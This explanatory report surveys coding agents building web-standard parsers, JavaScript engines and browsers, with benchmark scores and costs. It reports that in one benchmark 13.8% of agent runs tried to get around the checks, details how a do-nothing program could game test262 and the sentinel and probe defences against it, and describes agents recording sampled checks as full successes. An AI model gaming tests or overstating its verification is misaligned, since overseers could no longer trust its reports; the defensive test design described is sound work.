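GPT-5.3-Codex's URL parser is the best-measured implementation of a single web standard. The URL standard includes rules for relative addresses, the encoding of special characters and domain names in non-Latin scripts. The model passed every test with 926 lines of code, using about 11 million input tokens and 48,500 output tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.88, though their method undercounts the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 also passed every test, with 4,065 lines at a cost of $26.97.

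The URL result is also good evidence that an agent can work from a specification. Only about 122 of the tests were visible, so GPT-5.3-Codex had to get most of the rules from somewhere else. It could have searched the web, but its log for this task contains no outside searches, so the rules must have come from the supplied documents or the model's training. Of its 125 logged actions, about nine were spent on the task description, the specification and the visible tests, and about 67 on reading code.

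The HTML result is impressive but harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 matched Stenström's 100% in half a day, without anyone directing it and with a tenth of the tests. But 14% of its 2,179 logged actions used outside resources, and the html5lib tests and several finished parsers are public, so it may have had more help than the task supplied. Persistence probably mattered too, since Opus 4.5 stopped after an hour and 181 actions, having passed little more than half the tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5's many small patches to the parser's state machine began to conflict.

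In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a succession of short-lived agents built a software version of WebGL, the standard for 3D graphics in web pages. After a series of repairs and regressions, it passed 2,017 of the 2,019 pages in the conformance tests.

Agents scored lower on *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark of 20 long programming tasks. One task was to add a family of instructions to a WebAssembly interpreter, which was then checked with 31,767 assertions. The tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had between 2 and 10. The best of 13 combinations of agent and model completed the task in fewer than 30% of its attempts. Most of the tasks are unrelated to web standards, so this result shows only that agents can still fail long, strictly tested tasks. In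 13.8% of the runs, agents tried to get around the checks instead of doing the work.

### Where one standard meets another

In each of these experiments, the agent built one component, which either fit into existing software or stood alone. Neither JustHTML nor its JavaScript port runs scripts, for example, so neither has to handle the interruptions that scripts cause in a browser. The 13 tests that Codex skipped in the port all involved scripting. The WebAssembly program only had to check whether a file was valid, not run it or connect it to a page.

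IndexedDB depends more on other web standards, and many of Claude's failures occurred where it interacts with them. Claude's version fell behind fake-indexeddb mainly on tests of structured cloning (the HTML Standard's procedure for copying JavaScript values), the storage of blobs (pieces of binary data, defined by the File API specification), the properties of one kind of object, and errors for invalid keys. Claude also had to write stand-ins for some browser features to get the tests to run.

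Vercel, a web hosting company, wrote a new implementation of the Streams standard in February 2026, mostly with AI. Streams let a program handle data in pieces as it arrives. According to Vercel's *We Ralph Wiggumed WebStreams to make them 10x faster*, the new version passes 1,100 of 1,116 Web Platform Tests, one more than Node's own, and is up to 14.6 times faster. Almost every shortcut the engineers tried broke a test, and the test was usually right. Sending all data through an older Node function, for example, caused 72 failures. Other tests depended on JavaScript's own rules for promises, the objects that stand for results not yet available. When a program completes a promise with an object, JavaScript calls the object's `then` method if it has one. Some Streams tests deliberately put such a method on the data.

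A standard's own tests can therefore catch some conflicts with related standards. But Vercel's engineers could rely on Node's promises being correct. An agent that writes a whole engine must also write the promises, so when a Streams test fails, the mistake could be in the streams code or the promises code.

These standards also suit agents better than some others because the URL and HTML standards give parsing algorithms step by step, and WebAssembly defines its file format exactly. None of the experiments covered CSS layout, where the older specifications are less explicit.

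ECMA-262 has step-by-step algorithms too, but its syntax, objects and built-in functions depend on one another much as separate standards do. One SWE-AGI task was to build an interpreter for a subset of ECMA-262, and none of the four models solved it. GPT-5.2-Codex came closest, passing 604 of 618 tests after 42 hours.

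## Can agents write a JavaScript engine?

By mid-2026 a coding agent could write most of a JavaScript interpreter in a working day. In *js262-faceoff*, the pseudonymous programmer Seconds_0 (2026) describes giving several models eight hours, plus an hour to wrap up, to write a JavaScript engine in C from an empty folder. The best engine, written by Claude Fable 5, passed 97.7% of 91,280 cases from test262. GPT-5.2-Codex had reached the same percentage on SWE-AGI's JavaScript task, but that task covered only part of the language.

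### The rules of the contest

The agents could use only C's standard and mathematics libraries. They could read ECMA-262, test262 and MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers, but not the source code of any existing engine or parser. They might otherwise have copied from many engines. Averick (2026) reports in *What runs your JavaScript?* that one public catalogue lists over a hundred, and *JavaScript engines zoo*, by the catalogue's maintainer, ivankra, provides scripts for building the open-source ones.

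Each agent worked alone on a rented machine with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, and nobody helped it after the first prompt. A script restarted the agent whenever it stopped. The Claude models began a new session at every restart and had to work out the state of the project from the code, a status file and the commit history. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, which resumed the earlier session. The results therefore depend on both the model and its harness.

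The agents had all of test262 on their machines, along with the program that would run the official scoring. Their prompt included an instruction to measure progress on small samples, because early full runs had used up the machines' memory. Seconds_0 scored the finished code on separate machines. It compiled each engine twice, once normally and once with extra checks that stop the program at memory errors C does not prevent, such as reading past the end of an array. The ranking counted only the cases that passed in the checked version.

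### How a program that did nothing passed 79% of the cases

When an ordinary test262 file runs to the end without an uncaught exception, the engine exits with code 0 and the test runner records a pass. But a program can exit with code 0 without opening the file. Seconds_0 tried a program that only exits with code 0, and it passed about 79% of the cases. The failures were mostly tests that expect an error and asynchronous tests, which must print a message when their delayed work finishes.

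Seconds_0 dealt with this in several steps:

1. The runner adds a last line to each test that prints a random code. An ordinary test now passes only if that code appears in the output, so the program that does nothing scores zero.
2. The runner adds the same kind of line to tests that expect an error. Otherwise an engine could tell the two kinds of test apart by looking for the line. A program that finds the code in the text and prints it, without running anything, can still pass the ordinary tests, but it fails the ones that expect an error.
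3. The runner replaces the comment block at the top of each test, which gives the expected result, with the same number of blank lines. It also gives the files random names.
4. For each scoring run, Seconds_0 generates 40 extra programs with random numbers in them, works out the answers separately and keeps the programs off the agents' machines. An engine has to calculate the answers to pass these probes. They don't add to the score, but a high score with failed probes counts as evidence of cheating.

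A simplified test of the sum from the sample page would reach the engine looking something like this:

```js

assert.sameValue(1 + "2", "12");
print("Test262Sentinel:7f3a91");
```

To pass, an engine has to evaluate the sum, compare the result and then run the `print` call. If it gets the sum wrong, the assertion throws an exception and the last line never runs.

Seconds_0 also cut the scoring machines off from the network and checked that no submission had linked in an outside library. To test the safeguards, Seconds_0 wrote several cheating programs. One that copied the codes out of the text failed every probe, while Node, which runs Chrome's V8, passed them all. The changes barely affected QuickJS-NG, a human-written interpreter, which scored within 0.08% of its earlier result.

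An agent determined to cheat could still have earned points on the ordinary tests, so Seconds_0 relied on the probes and on reviews of the code and session logs to detect cheating, and these found none. The scoring was lenient on tests that expect an error, because it checked only the kind of error the engine reported, not when it reported it. Of these 4,647 tests, 4,581 expect a syntax error before the script starts, but an engine that reported the error halfway through the script would also have passed.

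### The scores

Seconds_0 ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 a second time, at maximum effort and with a standing instruction to divide the work among parallel agents. Seconds_0 also ran Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that run ended early when the quota ran out and the login expired.

| Engine | Cases passed | Share | Lines of C | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89,191 | 97.7% | 30,043 | 4.9 million |
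| Claude Fable 5, parallel agents | 88,347 | 96.8% | 43,599 | 11.7 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8, parallel agents | 84,740 | 92.8% | 33,221 | 7.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81,160 | 88.9% | 19,901 | 30.3 million |
| QuickJS-NG 0.15.0 (human-written) | 78,710 | 86.2% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59,439 | 65.1% | 15,683 | 6.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 41,702 | 45.7% | 10,777 | Not comparable |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (incomplete) | 29,549 | 32.4% | | |

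Fable 5 wrote a working core first, then the main built-in objects, then modules, shared memory and arbitrarily large integers. By its own sampling, it was at 84% after about five hours. It was still fixing details of date handling and regular expressions during the final wrap-up, which overran to about two hours because of a fault in the contest's script. Only six cases passed in its normal version but failed in the memory-checked one, compared with 856 for GPT-5.5.

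Fable 5 also used fewer billable tokens, about 16 million compared with Opus 4.8's 169 million, not counting text reread from the cache. Opus 4.8 worked in 215 short turns and Fable 5 in nine long ones. Splitting the work among parallel agents raised Opus 4.8's score by 3.9 points and lowered Fable 5's by 0.9, while using more than three times as many tokens.

GPT-5.5's engine was worse than its 45.7% pass rate suggests. It failed three of the 40 probes by computing wrong answers. Seconds_0 also gave the engines six small programs, such as a sorting job and a string-handling job. GPT-5.5's engine finished all six but printed a wrong result each time, while the four engines from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 got all six right. Silently getting ordinary arithmetic wrong is worse than crashing on a missing feature, but a pass rate counts both as failures.

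Claude helped Seconds_0 run the contest and write it up, but the scores came from the test runner. Comparing companies is less reliable than comparing Claude models, because the harnesses differed. Seconds_0 also ran each setup only once, so a gap of one or two points between adjacent setups in the table means little.

### Why 86% doesn't make QuickJS-NG a worse engine

Four of the engines that agents wrote in a day scored higher than QuickJS-NG, an actively maintained offshoot of QuickJS. Much of the difference probably comes from Temporal, a new date and time library for JavaScript, which accounts for about 9,206 of the 91,280 test262 cases, or 10%. The original QuickJS supports the 2025 edition of the standard, which does not include Temporal, and scored 82.5% in the same test.

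If QuickJS-NG failed all 9,206 Temporal cases, they would account for most of its 12,570 failures, and it would have passed about 96% of the other cases. Fable 5's engine failed only 2,089 cases in total, so it would have passed at least 97.5% of the other cases even if none of its failures involved Temporal. Its lead would then shrink from eleven points to a few. We can't tell whether Opus 4.8's engine would lead QuickJS-NG, because that depends on how much of Temporal it finished.

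The engines were also built for different purposes. The agents had one day to pass as many of these cases as they could. QuickJS-NG's developers have spent years on an engine that other programs can embed, and they care about its size and speed as well as its correctness. QuickJS itself adds only 367 KiB of code to a small program. This contest is little reason to choose Fable 5's engine over QuickJS-NG for a product.

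### Repairing the last 1,865 failures

Seconds_0 then started eight runs from Fable 5's engine, which had 2,089 failures. Of these, 224 needed several JavaScript programs to run at once, which the contest had never required, so the target was the other 1,865. The agents had six hours, plus half an hour to wrap up. Every case the engine already passed had to keep passing, with an allowance for one unreliable case. A run with more regressions than that scored zero, however many failures it had fixed.

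Five of the eight runs broke the condition. The full check ran all 91,280 cases in both versions of the engine and took about an hour, but the contest's script ended each agent turn after 45 minutes. Most agents therefore checked a sample of at most 3,000 cases, about 3% of the suite. The sampling tool picked the same evenly spaced cases every time, so rerunning it covered no new cases.

Opus 4.7 with parallel agents, for example, passed its final sample and recorded the check as successful, but the official check found 128 regressions in each version of the engine, all outside the sample.

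With parallel agents, Opus 4.8 produced fewer regressions, and Seconds_0 traced them to nine minutes in which the coordinating agent copied its helpers' work into the main code by hand. It left out one helper's check for memory that scripts may not change. Another change looked up a month in a twelve-entry table without checking that the number was in range. This had no visible effect in the normal version, but the memory-checked version stopped with an error. The damage did not show up in any of sixteen later samples.

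Only Fable 5 with parallel helpers completed the full check, which it started as a separate process that continued after the turn ended. The check found two regressions, which the agent repaired before submitting. This run also fixed the most failures, 1,243, after which the engine passed 99.07% of the suite. By the agent's own analysis, about 620 of the 1,865 failures could not be fixed under the contest's conditions, mainly because of how the runner handled scripts that load modules. If so, it fixed nearly all the others.

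Parallel agents had slightly hurt Fable 5's performance when it wrote an engine from scratch, but they suited this job, which was many small, mostly independent repairs. The run reached its 933rd repair in 1 hour 43 minutes, while Fable 5 without parallel agents took nearly five hours to get that far.

### Making the engine faster, twice

In the next contest, the agents started from the repaired engine and had four hours to make it faster, plus half an hour to wrap up. Seconds_0 measured seven kinds of work, including arithmetic, function calls and regular expressions, on programs the agents had not seen. The score was the geometric mean of the seven speed-ups, the usual way to average ratios. A wrong result voided the measurement, and the ban on regressions still applied. This time the samples were random, and the agents had a ready-made way to run the full check in the background.

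Most agents sped up the engine in similar ways, by caching the locations of object properties, allocating memory in large blocks and adding faster code for plain English text. Some runs produced an engine more than five times as fast as the starting one.

Seconds_0 later repeated the whole race on wiped machines. The only intended difference was that the two Fable 5 runs used a revised system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In the table, "out" means regressions disqualified the run, and the number is the score it would otherwise have received.

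| Model | Failures repaired | Speed-up, first race | Speed-up, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,170 | 3.94× | 3.15× |
| Claude Fable 5, parallel agents | 1,243 | 3.80× | 5.19× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 935 | 4.20× | 3.41× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, parallel agents | 778 (out) | 4.79× | 4.56× (out) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 873 (out) | 5.11× (out) | 2.76× (out) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, parallel agents | 1,000 (out) | 4.33× (out) | 4.23× (out) |
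| GPT-5.5 | 1,003 (out) | 1.38× | 1.27× |
| Gemini 3.5 | 913 (out) | 2.66× | 2.34× (out) |

The repeat is the best evidence on how far to trust a single run. Six of the eight setups were meant to be identical both times, and all six were slower in the repeat, by 0.10 to 2.35. Opus 4.7's engine fell from fastest to sixth fastest. The drops also appeared in Seconds_0, which timed the same files in both races, so the difference came from what the agents did, not from the measurements. For example, Opus 4.8 made 30 performance changes the first time and 17 in the repeat.

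This makes it hard to tell what effect the revised prompt had. Fable 5 with parallel agents improved from 3.80 to 5.19, but Fable 5 alone fell from 3.94 to 3.15. In the first race, Fable 5 alone worked on the code for 41 minutes, waited 71 minutes for the full check and then made no more changes to the engine, partly because it had placed its deadline 56 minutes too early. In the repeat, it kept improving the engine for almost two hours before starting the check, and it had the deadline right. But the file dates that had probably caused the earlier mistake were also more accurate in the repeat.

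Luck also decided who was disqualified. Opus 4.8 with parallel agents won the first race without running the full check. It used the same strategy in the repeat and was disqualified for two regressions out of 91,280 cases. Both came from a single test file, run in ordinary and strict mode, that contains a very large regular expression for matching emoji. The agent had moved some of the regular expression engine's working data to a different part of memory, which pushed that pattern over an internal limit. Seconds_0 estimates that the agent's random samples had about a one-in-four chance of catching this.

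Seconds_0 ran the first contest only once, and swings this large suggest that an agent's pass rate after eight hours might easily differ by several points in another run. Chance is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it could reverse the order of the two Fable 5 runs.

Going from an empty folder to a 99% engine running five times as fast took about 21 hours of working time. The original engine took ten hours, including a long wrap-up, repairs took six and a half, and speed improvements took four and a half. The total counts only the best of several runs at each stage, and some of those runs used parallel agents.

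### Two longer projects

Two programmers spent weeks on their engines instead of a day. Paulo Matos had a coding agent start one in Rust on 27 January 2026. He says he has not touched a line of the code and didn't even create the project's online repository himself (pmatos, 2026, *jsse*).

By late March, less than two months after the start, jsse passed all 99,020 test262 scenarios, counting runs in ordinary and strict mode separately. Matos included the tests for internationalisation and for old features that websites still use, both of which Seconds_0 had left out. He also let the agent use outside code, which the contest had banned, such as the Rust library ICU4X for time zones and calendars. The total excludes test262's staging folder, which holds tests not yet in the main suite. There, jsse passed 2,762 of 2,808.

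An engine can pass every test and still be unfinished. Matos's feature list describes jsse's formatting of dates and numbers for different languages as "partial", although the engine passes every test in that area. Either the list is out of date or the tests leave a good deal unchecked.

On 10 March, when jsse passed 99.81% of a slightly larger set that included staging tests, Matos ran two other engines on the same copy of test262. Boa, also written in Rust, passed 90.51% and Node passed 86.86%. As with QuickJS-NG, most of Node's failures (8,980 of 11,986) came from Temporal, which that version of Node did not include. Without those failures, Node's pass rate would have been about 96%. Matos's runner also skipped 799 module tests for Node because it could not run modules there.

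Speed was jsse's weak point. On a machine with 128 processor cores, running 64 tests at a time, jsse took 15 to 20 minutes to run test262. Node took about ten minutes and Boa about five, on roughly 10% fewer scenarios. According to its developers, QuickJS runs the suite in about two minutes on one core of a desktop computer. The comparison is rough because the runners and test selections differ and a few slow tests can hold up a whole run, but test selection alone cannot explain a gap that large.

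The main reason is that jsse is a tree-walking interpreter, which keeps the script as a tree of expressions and statements and revisits the branches each time the code runs. Most interpreters first translate the script into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions. Matos had expected bytecode to make jsse 10 to 100 times faster, but he and the agent worked on smaller inefficiencies first. Seven weeks after its perfect score, jsse ran the test suite 4.73 times as fast, still without bytecode. On JetStream, a standard set of JavaScript benchmarks, 19 programs ran 1.92 times as fast on average. Another seven that had crashed or run out of time now finished.

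The other long project is Gojiscript, a JavaScript interpreter written in Go. One programmer built it over two months with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing the agents' plans and code. It has about 58,000 lines of code and does use bytecode. It passes 43,895 of 45,087 test files, or 97.4%. That total excludes 7,774 files covering Temporal, internationalisation and the newest version of Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters. Counting those files as failures would lower the pass rate to 83%.

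Gojiscript's developer reports a 99% pass rate relative to QuickJS, counting 728 tests as passes because QuickJS also fails them. Excluding those tests barely changes the rate, since Gojiscript fails 464 of the 44,359 tests in its selection that QuickJS passes.

The developer started with a single agent and after about two weeks wrote a small program to manage several. He put each task on a card on a planning board. An agent wrote a plan, which he read and sent back with comments until he was satisfied. A second agent, working in its own copy of the code, carried out the plan, and he reviewed the result before merging it. He could keep two to five agents busy this way, limited by how fast he could read. He often found simpler solutions than the model first proposed.

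He also kept a file of the tests he expected to fail. When a change made one of them pass, the test runner removed it from the file, and any later failure of that test counted as a regression. This gave the agents a full-suite check, which many runs in Seconds_0's repair contest lacked, although an agent occasionally edited the file by mistake.

Gojiscript relies on other people's code for two important parts. Go supplies the garbage collector, which frees memory that a script no longer needs, while the contest's agents had to write their own in C. Regular expressions run on the C code from QuickJS. The developer asked an agent to replace that code, but the agent made little progress, which he attributes to giving it too little guidance. The contest's agents wrote their own regular expression engines as part of a day's work, but Fable 5 was still making small corrections to its engine in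 its last hour.

The longer projects did not clearly produce better engines than the contest. Jsse covers more of test262 than any other engine here, but it took seven or eight weeks. Gojiscript took two months, with an older model than the contest's Claude models and a human reading every plan. Fable 5 reached a comparable pass rate in a day, on a selection of tests that included Temporal. The one-day run left no human with knowledge of the code, whereas Gojiscript's developer understands what his engine does and is fairly happy with how it does it.

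### What these engines lack

The contest scored only the Test262 folders for the language itself and its built-in objects. It left out internationalisation, such as sorting names in Swedish order or writing a date the German way, and Annex B, the part of ECMA-262 that describes old features such as the `substr` method for cutting up strings. Annex B has only 1,086 test files by Gojiscript's count, but browsers need it because old pages still depend on it. jsse passes 100% of the Annex B tests and Gojiscript passes 99.2%, which suggests that agents can handle it.

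None of these projects set out to build a JIT compiler, the component that makes V8 fast. In an older QuickJS benchmark table, V8 scored 33,640 points with its JIT compiler and 1,916 without it, while QuickJS scored 942. The contest's engines became up to five times as fast, but Seconds_0 measured the speed-ups against the starting engine, so how they compare with V8 or QuickJS is unknown. A JIT compiler would also be harder to get right, because the machine code it generates must behave exactly like the interpreter. Test262 consists mostly of short scripts that finish before a JIT compiler would normally start work, so passing it would be weak evidence that the compiler was correct.

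The engines are also not connected to a web page. As Averick explains, a JavaScript engine runs inside a host program, such as a browser or Node. ECMA-262 defines strings, arrays and promises, but the browser provides `document`, which the sample page's script uses to find its paragraph. In the contest, the only extra function an engine had to provide was `print`.

In a browser, scripts and the browser engine share the DOM. When the sample script stores the paragraph in `p`, the JavaScript engine holds a reference to an object that belongs to the browser engine, and the paragraph holds a reference to the script's click handler. The garbage collector has to follow references in both directions. If it misses one, it may free an object that is still in use. If it keeps objects that are no longer needed, memory use grows for as long as the page stays open. The browser also has to decide when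 to run the click handler and how to order it with other waiting work.

Ladybird's engineers already had this connection when they used agents to translate part of their JavaScript engine, and Servo's developers connected their browser to Firefox's engine. An agent that builds a browser from scratch has to create the connection too. Claude has been doing this for Rašić since early October (*AI is building me a web browser*, 2026).

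## Can agents build a whole browser from nothing?

Coding agents can write a browser that shows many real websites legibly, and at least one person now reads the web in a browser that Claude wrote. Nobody has shown that such a browser supports nearly as much as Chrome, Firefox or Ladybird. Three projects from 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to compare. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds and at times thousands of agents to build a browser called FastRender. A programmer known as embedding-shapes, irritated by Cursor's publicity, directed a single agent for three days and published the result as one-agent-one-browser. To build SWB, Rašić told Claude which websites he wanted to read and left every technical decision to it.

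| | FastRender | one-agent-one-browser | SWB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Agents | About 2,000 at the peak, mostly GPT-5.2 | One Codex agent with GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, with smaller Claude models for easier work |
| Inputs | Specifications; reference images of pages | A requirements file and general working instructions | A list of websites; Chromium's behaviour for comparison |
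| Rules on outside code | None | No third-party Rust libraries; the operating system's own libraries allowed | No browser code or finished engines; general-purpose libraries allowed |
| People's role | Wrote the instructions and harness, started and stopped runs | Directed the agent throughout | Chose the sites and the features |
| Time | About three weeks; longest run about a week | Three days | Seven weeks of spare subscription capacity |
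| Cost | Perhaps hundreds of thousands to several million dollars | About €19 of a subscription | $7,000–10,000 at list prices |
| Code | 1 to 1.6 million lines of Rust | 20,000 lines of Rust | 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 of tests |
| Shows | Google, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, with glitches | Simple pages | News sites, Wikipedia, X and others |
| Cannot do | Run scripts (switched off) | Run scripts, submit forms | Run many complex web applications; save anything to disk |

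### How Cursor ran FastRender

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says he started the project in November 2025 as a personal experiment, to see how far Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could get with a hard task. He chose a browser because it is an enormous job, well specified and easy to judge by eye. Single agents kept improving, so he tried running many at once, and Cursor made it a research project with far more computing power. That phase lasted about three weeks, and the "week" in the headlines was its longest uninterrupted run.

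It is unclear how much code that run inherited. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it produced over a million lines in 1,000 files in a week, but he also told Willison that one of the borrowed libraries dated from before the project became a full browser.

Some agents planned the work and others carried out the tasks, with about 300 agents on each machine. Lin's team also split the work on the browser into several streams and gave each its own group of agents. On 22 January, the CSS group had been running for 46 hours. It had nine planners and had finished 232 tasks, with 111 more under way. One task dealt with cascade layers, which rank whole groups of style rules, and another with matching selectors faster.

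People could stop a run but not redirect it, so they influenced the result through the instructions they gave beforehand. Lin thinks the wording of these instructions mattered more than the model or the harness. The agents had the CSS drafts, ECMA-262 and the HTML and DOM Standards as files in the project, and cited them in many code comments. Early on, Lin had the agents compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. Rust's strict compiler also caught many mistakes before the code ran.

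### The code that would not compile

Cursor published Lin's post on 14 January 2026. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and was still very far from Chromium (The Hans India, *AI Builds a Web Browser in a Week*). Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that compiling the browser failed with 34 errors. The project's automatic checks were also failing, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no build instructions and named no working version, so nobody outside could check the screenshots. embedding-shapes argued that a browser should at least compile and display a trivial HTML file.

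Lin replied publicly that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete but returns it to a working state, and he merged a newer version that fixed the build. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that by 19 January he had followed Cursor's new instructions and had the browser running on his Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign floating near one of them. His own blog was legible, but the browser drew a closing quotation mark several times. Willison took these glitches as a sign that the agents had not just wrapped an existing engine. In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were all usable but a little slow.

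Lin had accepted broken code on purpose, because agents would spend their time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. Instead, one agent might break something and another repair it a few commits later. He described the error rate as stable. A hundred commits is also a short stretch of the project's history, less than two hours if its nearly 30,000 commits were spread evenly over three weeks.

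The critic's suspicion that the code had never compiled was probably wrong, because a program of over a million lines that had never compiled would have been very hard to repair in three days. The complaint about evidence was fair, though, since Cursor invited people to look at code they could not run.

### What "from scratch" meant

Truell had said the rendering engine was written from scratch and included a custom virtual machine for JavaScript. Readers found parts of Servo, the layout library Taffy, and the small JavaScript engine QuickJS in the project's list of dependencies. Some concluded that the agents had merely combined existing software.

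FastRender uses code from Mozilla's Servo engine to split HTML into tokens and match CSS selectors, and it also uses some of Servo's low-level data structures. Buntz overstates this by writing that FastRender uses the Servo engine. Taffy computes flexbox and grid layout, two of CSS's newer ways of arranging boxes. The agents copied Taffy's source into the project and kept changing it. They wrote the DOM, the cascade, painting, and the inline, block and table layout themselves. They used Skia for drawing and HarfBuzz for shaping text, as Chrome does.

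One agent added QuickJS as a stopgap because it needed a JavaScript engine before the others had finished theirs, and it noted that somebody should remove QuickJS later. Agents also put JavaScript behind a switch and turned it off while the engine was unfinished. The sample page from the first section could therefore show its digits in FastRender, but a click would add nothing.

Lin conceded part of the point. He had never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves, and he began replacing some of the borrowed ones. He proposed that a browser built "from scratch" may use a library if the major browsers use it too. Skia and HarfBuzz meet that standard, but Taffy doesn't. By the same standard, Ladybird still counts as a new engine even though it also draws with Skia, while the first version of Chrome would not because it used WebKit.

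The borrowed parts are little evidence of what agents can't build. Other agents had already written complete HTML parsers, and embedding-shapes's single agent wrote its own flexbox code later in January, with the same model. The agents may also have had less visible help from existing browsers. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who read the agents' planning documents and found that the agents had used Servo and Chromium as guides.

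### One million lines or three?

Truell's figure was over three million lines, and Lin's was over one million. Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, later told a conference that the agents had produced about 1.3 million in six days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, puts the total at roughly 1.6 million.

The larger figure counts everything in the repository. According to Buntz, its 5,732 Rust files hold 3.16 million lines, including third-party libraries, test material, the agents' scratch folders and generated documentation. The agents' own browser code is between 1 and 1.6 million lines. It was still growing after the announcement, which may explain much of that range.

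Software Improvement Group's estimate of 110 person-years is based on the larger line count. Scaled proportionally, the estimate for 1.3 to 1.6 million lines would be about 45 to 55 person-years. Neither estimate measures FastRender's quality. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer who takes part in TC39, calls FastRender "incredibly bloated" and says Ladybird and Servo do much more in about a million lines each.

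### A rendering loop that breaks the standard

The most specific criticism came from Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo. He accepted that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries, but said their design was "uniquely bad" and could never support a real engine.

Terzian, posting as gterzian, singled out the loop that decides when the page redraws. A browser works through a queue of tasks, such as handling a click or running a timer. After each task it performs a "microtask checkpoint", running the small jobs the task left behind, mostly follow-up code for promises. Scripts can also call `requestAnimationFrame` to run a function just before the next redraw. Comments in FastRender's code correctly described those functions as part of the step that the HTML Standard calls "update the rendering", but described that step as separate from ordinary tasks. Terzian replied that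 the standard defines the step as a task, so a checkpoint has to follow it. In an engine that gets this wrong, a promise's follow-up code could run later than the page's author expects.

Screenshots would not have revealed the mistake, because it concerns timing and because scripts were switched off. Terzian's remedy was to have people who know the standards write the architecture and review the agents' work.

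Software Improvement Group examined the code with its own rating tool and came to a similar view. FastRender scored 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture, because its parts depend too closely on one another. The firm expects a change to take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. The ratings probably cover some copied libraries and test material as well as the agents' work. They measure how the code is organised, and the firm ran no conformance tests.

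Lin told Willison that FastRender was only an exercise he gave a large group of agents so that he could study how they behave. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said he would not delete Chrome for FastRender, though he thought it was better than anything earlier models could have made.

### What FastRender cost

Cursor has not published the cost of its browser project. Lin wrote that it used trillions of tokens. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

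The CSS group's display allows a rough check of the token total. After 46 hours it showed 12.9 billion input tokens and 0.5 billion output tokens. If about 120 agents were working the whole time, each used about 2.4 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 2,000 agents would use 0.8 trillion tokens in a week, or about 2.5 trillion if the project had run at its peak for all three weeks. That fits Lin's "trillions" but is well below 10 trillion. Scaling the cost the same way gives hundreds of thousands of dollars. This estimate relies on one reading from one group, and earlier runs may have used more.

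According to the same display, the group used an average of about 39 million tokens for each of the 343 tasks it had started, including planning. GPT-5.3-Codex used 11 million to write a complete URL parser. The CSS tasks were probably harder in one respect, because every worker had to find its way around a very large program while other agents were changing it.

### One person, one agent and 20,000 lines

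A week and a half after criticising Cursor, embedding-shape published a browser, described in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* (2026). The rules allowed three days in total, and the browser had to support Windows, macOS and Linux. The agent could not use third-party Rust libraries, but it could use the libraries that come with each operating system. Codex, running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, started from two files: a list of requirements for this project and a set of working instructions that the programmer reuses elsewhere.

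About 14,000 of the 20,000 lines are the browser engine and the code for showing a window on Linux. The other 6,000 add support for Windows and macOS. The programmer estimated the cost at about €19, for three days of a €200 monthly subscription, and would not have attempted the project at list prices.

Willison downloaded the one-megabyte Mac version and opened his blog in it. Everything was in the right place, including the gradients and a small vector icon, but one image was missing. The result was about as good as when he loaded the same page in FastRender, which has roughly 70 times as much code.

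One blog is a small sample. Another tester, using an old version of Windows, got chaotic results on other simple pages, with text in odd sizes and links that were blue on some pages and not on others. The developer explained that the browser has no default stylesheet, the built-in rules that browsers apply before a site's own. FastRender's agents were also attempting much more, including a JavaScript engine, and a static page shows none of that work.

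one-agent-one-browser has no JavaScript and cannot submit a form. Its developer warns people not to open arbitrary websites in it without isolating it from the rest of the computer, and expects that an audit would find at least ten serious security flaws.

The programmer's skill mattered, but it came from long experience of testing and software design rather than from building browsers. They were mainly a web developer and did not know how to program windows on any of the three operating systems. They doubted they could have done the job at all without an agent.

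"No dependencies" has limits here as well. On Linux, the finished program loads 78 system libraries, including ones for drawing, image formats and encryption, which provide much the same kind of help that Skia and HarfBuzz gave FastRender. The agent itself wrote the parts specific to browsers, which are parsing, styles and layout.

### SWB, a browser defined by a list of websites

In early October 2026, Rašić asked Claude to build a browser because he wanted to see how a fully autonomous system behaves on a large project over time. He had tested new models for a year and a half by asking for small games, which the latest models build easily.

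He defined "from scratch" in advance. Claude could not copy code from Chromium, Firefox or Ladybird, or reuse a finished engine such as Servo or V8. It could use general libraries, for example to decode images, but had to write anything specific to browsers itself. It also had to record every library and outside source it used.

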